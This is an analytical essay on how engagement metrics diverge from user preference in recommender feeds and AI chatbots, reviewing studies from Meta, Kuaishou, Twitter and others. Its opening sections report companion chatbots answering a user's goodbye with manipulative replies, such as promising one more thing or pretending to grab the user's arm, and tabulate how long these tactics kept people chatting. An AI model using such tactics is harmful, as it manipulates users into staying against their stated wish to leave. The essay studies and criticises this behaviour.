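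The audit doesn't show why the apps behaved this way. The companies earn more when people stay longer, and some may have trained their models to prolong conversations. But on three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, and a character may be clingy because its creator wrote it that way.

To measure the effect on people, the researchers built a companion chatbot and had 1,161 American adults talk to it for 15 minutes, then send a goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies, chosen at random, and people could leave at once or chat for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table shows results from both experiments.

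| Reply to the goodbye | Further time | Further messages | Intention to quit (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
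| Says it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

The promise of one more thing worked best: people stayed six times as long as after a neutral goodbye and sent nearly 16 times as many messages. De Freitas and colleagues repeated this comparison with 1,160 other people and found that the hook made them more curious but didn't make them expect more enjoyment. After a 15-minute chat, curiosity averaged 68 out of 100 with the hook and 52 without it, while expected enjoyment averaged 57 with it and 58 without. This resembles "wanting" without "liking", although the study didn't measure either in the neuroscientists' sense.

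Some of the other extra messages expressed politeness or annoyance. The researchers read 250 conversations that continued after one of the five manipulative replies. In about three-quarters of them, the person said again that they wanted to leave. An engagement log would count each such statement as another message.

Retention might not expose the most effective tactic either. When a chatbot pretended to grab the user's arm, people became much more inclined to quit, so a company that tracked return visits would have a reason to stop doing it. The most effective tactic, promising one more thing, did not have this effect. A company that ran an A/B test of goodbyes with and without that promise might see longer conversations and no loss of users, and conclude that people preferred the promise.

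These results have limits. The participants were paid and said goodbye because they were instructed to, so they may have been in less of a hurry than someone who had to leave. They were asked whether continuing *would be* fun, so their answers don't show how they felt about the extra minute afterwards. People might also tire of the hook if they heard it every evening for a month. Still, the participants had the same kind of conversation before the goodbye, and one sentence increased the time they stayed after it sixfold. The extra time therefore can't reflect a stronger preference they already had for the companion.

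### What developers say they optimise

OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. The company also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. But it does track whether people return each day, week or month, which it regards as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

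The company has repeated part of this commitment since it turned to advertising. In January, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) said, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." In May, OpenAI announced in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that it would extend its ad trial to five more countries. Advertising still gives the company a stronger financial reason to keep people chatting.

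OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) discusses the public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. It describes a commitment to optimise replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This wording would allow OpenAI to increase time that it considers beneficial, so the commitment depends on how the company tells the two kinds of time apart.

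Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, is more sceptical of return visits. Its *Claude is a space to think* argues that advertisements would create an incentive to maximise how long people use Claude and how often they return. It says neither measure necessarily matches helpfulness, because the most useful conversation may be a short one. But Anthropic sells subscriptions, so it also has a commercial interest in people coming back.

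Outsiders can check some of this by testing how the models behave. OpenAI has published a set of tests based on its specification and admits that its models don't yet fully follow it. Anthropic has published a similar document, called a constitution, and promises to report where Claude departs from it. Independent researchers can also run audits. *SpecEval* (2025), for example, compares models' behavior with their developers' published specifications. Anyone could also end a thousand conversations with ChatGPT or Claude by saying goodbye and count the replies that try to prolong the conversation.

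Such tests can't show what a company rewarded in training. Suppose a chatbot ends many answers by offering to turn them into a table. The company may have rewarded longer conversations, or users may have rated answers with the offer more highly, perhaps because they wanted the table. To tell which, an outsider would need to see the reward signals, their weights and the results the company used to decide which version to launch. X has published comparable information about its feed, but in its two accounts of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI named only some of the signals and gave no weights.

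### When people return because the assistant helps

OpenAI's reason for watching return visits is plausible, because people use ChatGPT for many practical tasks and could go elsewhere if it did them badly. *What ChatGPT Users Want* summarises a study in which OpenAI and a Harvard economist analysed 1.58 million messages from May 2024 to July 2025. Guidance accounted for 28.3% of use, writing for 28.1% and seeking information for 21.3%. According to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, about one message in ten involved tutoring.

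These figures show what people ask for but not whether the answers helped. People can quickly tell whether a letter reads well, but it is much harder to judge guidance about a marriage or a career, where a flattering answer may feel as helpful as a good one.

Even for practical tasks, more visits can mean worse answers. Suppose a woman brings ten problems a month to an assistant and returns to each until it is solved. She makes about 11 visits if the assistant has a 90% chance of solving the problem on each visit, and 20 if it has a 50% chance. But if the weaker assistant annoys her and she brings it only four problems, she makes 8. Either assistant could therefore look better when judged by visits, depending on how readily she gives up on the weaker one.

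A company could learn more by recording whether the problem was solved. It could randomly assign users to a chatbot that stops when the task is done or one that then suggests something further, and check results that don't depend on the user's mood, such as whether the code ran or the refund arrived. If the second group talked for longer, the extra time was probably useful if they also solved more problems, and probably not if they solved the same number.

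Researchers could also pay randomly chosen regular users to go without the assistant for a month, as Allcott and colleagues did with Facebook. If people got as much done and then wanted less money to give it up again, many of their earlier visits were probably due to habit. If they got less done, the assistant may have been helping them, but they may also have lost the skill of working without it. Following them for longer would help separate these explanations, because a lost skill should gradually return with practice.

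Companion chatbots are harder to assess because people may use them just for the conversation. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research, some of it their own, in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness, so a lonely person who returns every evening may be getting what she needs. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to a companion that lets them leave or one that tries to keep them, then comparing how lonely they feel after several months and how much time they spend with friends.

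## Ways to correct the measure

To find out how engagement relates to preference, a company has to compare it with a measure it trusts more, such as survey answers, a button that people press for only one reason, return visits or a list of interests that the person has approved. Each of these measures depends on its own assumptions.

### Predicting survey answers

A company can't ask people about every video, so it asks about a few and trains a model to predict the other answers. In January 2026 Meta described such a system for Facebook Reels, its feed of short videos:

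1. In randomly chosen sessions, the app asks people to what extent the video they have just seen matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5.
2. Engineers weight the answers to correct for the fact that some kinds of people respond more often than others, then reduce each answer to yes or no.
3. A small model learns to predict the yes or no. Its inputs include the main ranking model's existing predictions of what the person will do, along with features of the user and the video.
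4. The ranking formula gives a modest boost to videos with a high predicted chance of a match and demotes those with a low one.

The new model identified videos that matched people's interests better than the simpler rule Meta had used before. Its precision, the share of the videos it picked out that viewers agreed were matches, was 63.2%, compared with 48.3% for the rule. It also found 66.1% of true matches, up from 45.4%, and overall accuracy rose from 59.5% to 71.5%.

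These figures imply that about 39% of the surveyed videos counted as matches. Out of 1,000 videos, the old rule would have picked about 370 and been right about 180 of them, while the new model would pick about 410 and be right about 260. Always guessing "no match" would have been right 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rule. But Meta doesn't explain how that rule worked, so the 48.3% doesn't show how well watch time alone predicts interest.

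In an A/B test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The better ratings show that the model's predictions work in a live feed. They are weaker evidence that the feed improved, because the model was trained on the same kind of question. A woman may find that videos about celebrity divorces match her interests perfectly and still wish she watched fewer of them.

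Reducing the answers to yes or no also discards most of the scale's information about how strong a preference is. If 4 and 5 both count as yes, the model gets the same target for a video someone loves as for one she only likes.

#### Fewer than 100 answers in a million views

Li, He and colleagues (2026) describe a similar effort at Kuaishou in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*. Below the playing video, the app asks viewers whether they are satisfied with it, and they can tap "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain". The question appears on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those get a response, so a million views produce fewer than 100 answers.

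If one model learned from these answers and from ordinary viewing data together, the answers would have almost no effect on it. The researchers therefore gave the answers a small set of parameters of their own, which the viewing data can't overwrite. Training minimises

total loss = behaviour loss + *λ*₁ × questionnaire loss + *λ*₂ × alignment loss.

The first term trains the main ranker to order videos as people's behaviour suggests. The second trains the separate part to rank videos people found satisfying above those they didn't. The third pushes the main ranker to make the same distinction, using the separate part for comparison. The engineers choose the two *λ*s, which set how much weight the answers get.

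In a seven-day A/B test in two parts of the service, satisfied answers rose by 0.9% in one part and 0.5% in the other, and dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%, respectively. Watch time rose by about half a percent in both.

The question appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video. This stops people from judging videos they have hardly seen, but it also means the answers come only from those who stayed. The method also learns from which of two videos ranks higher, not by how much. The gap between their scores grows as people more consistently call one satisfying and the other not, even if nobody feels strongly about either.

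Li and colleagues checked whether the answers were meaningful by comparing them with behaviour. People who answered "dissatisfied" had engaged less with that video than they usually did, and people who answered "satisfied" had engaged more, which suggests that they weren't tapping at random. But if answers always matched behaviour, the company wouldn't need to ask, so the most informative answers are the ones that don't match.

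Predictions of survey answers are also rough. Cunningham and colleagues report that on one platform the predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, a model with that correlation puts two randomly chosen videos in the right order only 56% of the time. It can still improve a feed with many candidate videos, because the tenth with the highest predictions would get answers about 0.35 standard deviations above the average.

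### Asking people whether they will come back

*Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 Meta paper by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, compared the interest question with two others. The surveys ran in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. They appeared at random, including after videos that people had skipped, which avoids Kuaishou's problem of getting answers only from people who stayed.

| Question after a video | Answers | Accuracy in predicting next-day return |
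|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.0% |
| Did it match your interests? | 58,872 | 78.2% |
| Was it worth your time? | 76,263 | 78.0% |
| How likely are you to return for more posts like this? | 63,708 | 83.0% |

The model in the first row already used data on what each person had done over the previous 28 days and on the day of the survey. Adding the answer about returning still removed more than a fifth of its errors, while the other two answers barely improved it.

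Answers to the three questions were related. When the researchers averaged each person's answers for one kind of content, the intention to return had a correlation of 0.63 with finding videos worth the time and 0.58 with interest. The intention to return was more closely related to worth for subjects such as learning and DIY, and to interest for celebrities, technology and fashion.

Users' answers about whether they intended to return overlapped little with likes, watch time and other engagement signals. The researchers measured the overlap using mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and found values below 0.15 for every signal. The answers improved the forecast of who came back, which shows that they contained useful information. Low overlap alone would not show this, because random answers would overlap even less.

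For ranking, the researchers trained a model to predict whether a person would call her return likely or unlikely, leaving out neutral answers. The predicted probability *p* then changes a video's score:

- If *p* is above 0.76, the score rises by a fixed amount.
- If *p* is below 0.38, the score falls in proportion to 0.38 − *p*.
- Otherwise the score stays the same.

A video with a *p* of 0.77 therefore gets the same boost as one with 0.99, which means the formula measures degrees of reluctance but not of enthusiasm.

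In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026, and the like rate rose by 0.169%. Reported content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" feedback by 2.6%. The researchers label these changes as percentages in one place and percentage points in another, so some exact sizes are unclear, but the effect on sessions was evidently very small.

#### Whether a forecast of return measures value

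The question asks how *likely* someone is to come back, not whether they want to. A woman who has deleted an app twice and reinstalled it both times could truthfully answer "very likely". Her answer would predict her behaviour well, and the company would learn to show her more of what she has been trying to give up. Checking answers against next-day returns can't reveal this problem, because she does return.

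The same objection applies to the comparison between questions. The "worth your time" question didn't help predict whether people would return, but a video can be worth someone's time without giving them a reason to open the app tomorrow. The man with the dripping tap doesn't need another repair video once he has fixed it. A company that keeps only the survey questions that predict return will forecast return well but lose an independent check on whether returning is good for people.

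The fall in complaints is some evidence that the new ranking didn't draw people back with videos they disliked. This evidence is only partly independent, because the model's inputs included signs of negative feedback. Bakhshi and colleagues limit their claim to short-term return. They could have learned more by asking both groups in the A/B test whether the videos were worth their time. If the new ranking increased people's intention to return but didn't make them more likely to say the videos were worth their time, it would probably have strengthened a habit.

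### Separating lasting returns from brief ones

In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) try to distinguish impulsive from considered return visits by how long each visit influences later ones. They assume that content that leaves a person wanting more pulls her back strongly for a short time, while the pull of useful content is weaker but lasts longer.

In their model, a person's rate of visits at any moment is

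*μ* + the sum, over all her past visits, of *α*₁*β*₁e^(−*β*₁*s*) + *α*₂*β*₂e^(−*β*₂*s*).

Here *μ* is the rate at which she would visit anyway, and *s* is the time since the past visit. Each *α* is the average number of further visits that the past visit directly causes, and each *β* is the speed at which that effect fades. The first term stands for impulse and the second for benefit. Impulse fades faster, so *β*₁ is larger than *β*₂.

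Suppose an evening of gossip leads to further visits only through impulse and a documentary only through benefit, and each causes 0.4 further visits on average. Suppose also that *β* is 2 per day for the gossip and 0.2 for the documentary.

| Further visits caused | Gossip | Documentary |
|---|---|---|
| Within one day | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Later | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Total | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The gossip would score nearly five times as high as the documentary on next-day return, but the documentary would score about six times as high as the gossip on a measure that ignored the first day. If the model is right, companies that judge content by next-day return are mostly measuring impulse.

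To use the model, the researchers describe each user by two lists of numbers, one for what attracts her on impulse and one for what benefits her. How well the items in a session match each list determines the two *α*s for that session. The researchers find the lists that best explain when users came back, then rank items by the benefit list alone. They prove that the two effects can be told apart under mild conditions, provided the data follow the model. In simulations, this ranking gave users much more benefit than ranking by engagement.

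Agarwal and colleagues used only synthetic data, in which people behaved as the model assumes. On a real service, a slow effect isn't necessarily a benefit. In the bonus experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people still used social media less up to six weeks after the payments ended. If habits fade that slowly, a feed that builds a habit will produce the same lasting increase in return visits that Agarwal and colleagues attribute to benefit. They state that they don't model long-term addictive behaviour.

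Habit causes an error when certain content strengthens it, because the model then counts the extra visits as evidence that the content was good for the user. If a user opens an app every morning regardless of what it showed them the day before, those visits become part of *μ* and no item gets credit for them.

### Calibrating other signals with one trusted button

Another approach uses one action whose meaning seems clear to work out what other actions mean. Milli and colleagues proposed this in the 2020 paper that gave the angry reply as an example of engagement without value. They tested it on millions of Twitter users, using notifications about tweets. The notifications had a "See less often" button, and the researchers assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

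Suppose, for example, that people click on 2% of notifications sent at random and 3% of those chosen by an algorithm. The researchers assumed that people value none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones. If people click on the chosen notifications they don't value at the same 2% rate as the random ones, they must click on 4% of those they do value for the average to be 3%. Two-thirds of the clicks on chosen notifications would therefore be on ones that people value.

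Suppose people press "See less often" on 3% of those clicked notifications. All the presses come from the unvalued third, so the rate within that third is 9%. If people press the button on 0.9% of the notifications they both clicked on and replied to, a tenth of these were unvalued. A clicked notification that gets a reply would then have a 90% chance of being valued.

The last step assumes that, among people who clicked on a notification and didn't value it, those who replied are as likely to press the button as those who didn't reply. Researchers call this an identifying assumption, because without it the same data would fit many different estimates of a reply's value. The assumption could easily fail. Someone who didn't value a notification may still reply to tell a stranger he is wrong, and then not press the button because she wants to see his answer. The method would then wrongly count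 her reply as evidence that she valued the notification.

In the Twitter results, the probability that a user valued the content was 65% given a click, 84% given a click on a link in the tweet, 80% given lingering for more than 6 seconds, 95% given lingering for more than 12 seconds, and 93% given a reply. The figure for replies may be right for notifications, which often concern people the user knows or follows, but it could also reflect the problem with arguments.

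An earlier version of the model estimated a 32% probability that people valued a notification they clicked, less than the 50% that the researchers had assumed for an average notification. People often have to open a notification before they know that they don't want it, so clicks and button presses tended to occur together. Once the researchers accounted for this, the model treated clicks as evidence of value.

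The model could also account for combinations of actions in a way that a weighted sum can't. A long stay in the app indicated value with a probability of 91% if the person had opened the notification from her phone's home screen, but 64% if she had clicked on it inside the app. In the second case she was already using Twitter and probably had other reasons to stay.

The comparison between random and chosen notifications is probably the weakest part. The researchers call it a rough heuristic and warn that an algorithm trained on clicks may get more of them for reasons other than value. If the extra clicks in the example came from more tempting headlines, the calculation would still count them as a sign of value. The researchers also checked only whether the resulting order of signals looked sensible, and suggested comparing the results with surveys as a further test.

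Even if every assumption holds, the method treats value as either present or absent. A probability of 95% means the person almost certainly valued the notification, but she may have valued it only slightly.

### Acting on declared wishes

A company can also let people tell it what they want. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that lists a person's apparent interests in ordinary words and lets her correct them. A language model proposes interests from her recent activity, and the system keeps those supported by enough of her past behaviour. On Instagram, she can see part of the list, delete an interest such as "reality TV" and add one such as "painting". Her changes override anything the system later infers.

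When a person adds an interest such as painting, the system searches for videos about it, raises their scores and can reserve a few of the top places for them. On average, 79.6% of the interests a person had just added produced a matching video the same day. In a randomised test that switched these steps off one after another, a similar measure of delivery fell by 33.5 percentage points in total.

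When 393 users rated 7,261 of the displayed interests, they accepted about 88.5% as accurate. Of the rejected interests, 41% reflected things people had viewed without personal interest, and 29% reflected passing interests. So about 5% of the rated interests came from viewing without personal interest. This suggests that behaviour usually identifies the topics that interest people. The ratings don't show whether it also identifies how much they care about each topic, and people may readily accept a broad label such as "cooking".

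#### Less time and more approval

People who had declared an interest responded differently to videos that matched it than to their other recommendations on Instagram:

| | Matching videos | Other recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Share liked | 11.55% | 9.90% |
| Requests for more like it, per request for less | 6.44 | 2.95 |
| Skipped within three seconds | 1.6 points more | – |
| Time per video | 10% less | – |

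If Instagram judged these videos by time spent, it would conclude that people wanted them less, whereas likes or requests for more would lead it to the opposite conclusion.

The comparison isn't randomised, so something other than the declared interest may have caused the differences. For example, videos about painting may be shorter than the rest of someone's feed. The ranking could also explain the shorter stays. Other videos are shown mainly because the system predicts that they will hold the viewer's attention, while videos matching a declared interest get a boost and can be shown even when that prediction is weaker. We would then expect shorter stays even if the viewer valued both kinds equally. The result also depends on the comparison, since matching recommendations held people 26% longer per video than videos they had found through Instagram's search.

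Guo and colleagues randomised parts of the system to see what it delivers, but they didn't test whether people were better off. Researchers could test this by letting everyone declare their interests, acting on those interests for a randomly chosen half, and later asking both groups whether their time had been well spent.

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, the experiment on actual and ideal wants, comes closer to such a test. Among its 6,488 participants, recommendations that followed people's ideals got somewhat fewer clicks, but people felt their time was better spent.

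#### Combining wishes with behaviour

People's declared wishes are hard to combine with their behaviour, partly because researchers usually test recommenders on past clicks. In such a test, using a reader's declared interest in science can improve a recommender's score only if the reader also clicked on science. Higley, Burke and colleagues report in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building a News Recommender* (2025) that they found no news recommendation papers that used readers' declared interests as a signal. Their own service lets subscribers rate 14 topics, but they had no straightforward way to decide how much weight to give those ratings relative to clicks, so they continued to rely largely on reading the results and judging for themselves.

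Most users also never tell a platform what they prefer. According to Cunningham and colleagues, on most platforms no more than a few percent of users adjust the ranking through controls other than following accounts. One platform increased the use of its controls by as much as ten times with changes such as making them easier to find.

Leaving a default setting unchanged is weak evidence that a person prefers it, as with the employees who joined a savings plan because they were enrolled automatically. An internal Meta document from 2021 compared two ways of offering to hide the number of likes on posts. When people had to choose to hide the number, 0.72% did, but when it was hidden by default, 35% left it hidden.

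### What the corrections cost in engagement

Changes that improve quality can lower engagement at first and raise it later. After YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. After three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group.

Facebook observed the reverse when it removed some of its quality measures, mainly those against clickbait and pages full of advertisements, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most metrics and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. In both cases, a launch test of one to two weeks would probably have favoured the version that later did worse.

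When Cunningham and colleagues reviewed the evidence on surveys in 2024, five of the seven platforms at their workshop already used predicted survey answers. Several reported that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but the researchers knew of no clear public evidence. The newer experiments partly fill this gap. Retention and engagement both rose in the tests of the Reels interest survey, the question about returning and Kuaishou's questionnaire.

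These results probably make the corrections look less harmful to engagement than they are. A company is more likely to launch a method that raises engagement, and more likely to publish one that it has launched. Engineers also choose how much weight to give the predicted answers, and they can reduce it if people start to watch less. The tests of the return question and of Kuaishou's questionnaire lasted only 14 and 7 days respectively, too short to show a delayed effect in either direction.

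A correction is easiest to adopt when a feed contains many videos that people click on and then regret, because replacing them can improve both survey answers and retention. Lower engagement is harder to avoid when people enjoy content they would ideally see less of. Ranking by ideal preferences lowered clicks, and matching people's declared interests was associated with less time per video. Neither study ran long enough to show whether people would make up for these losses by staying with the service for years.
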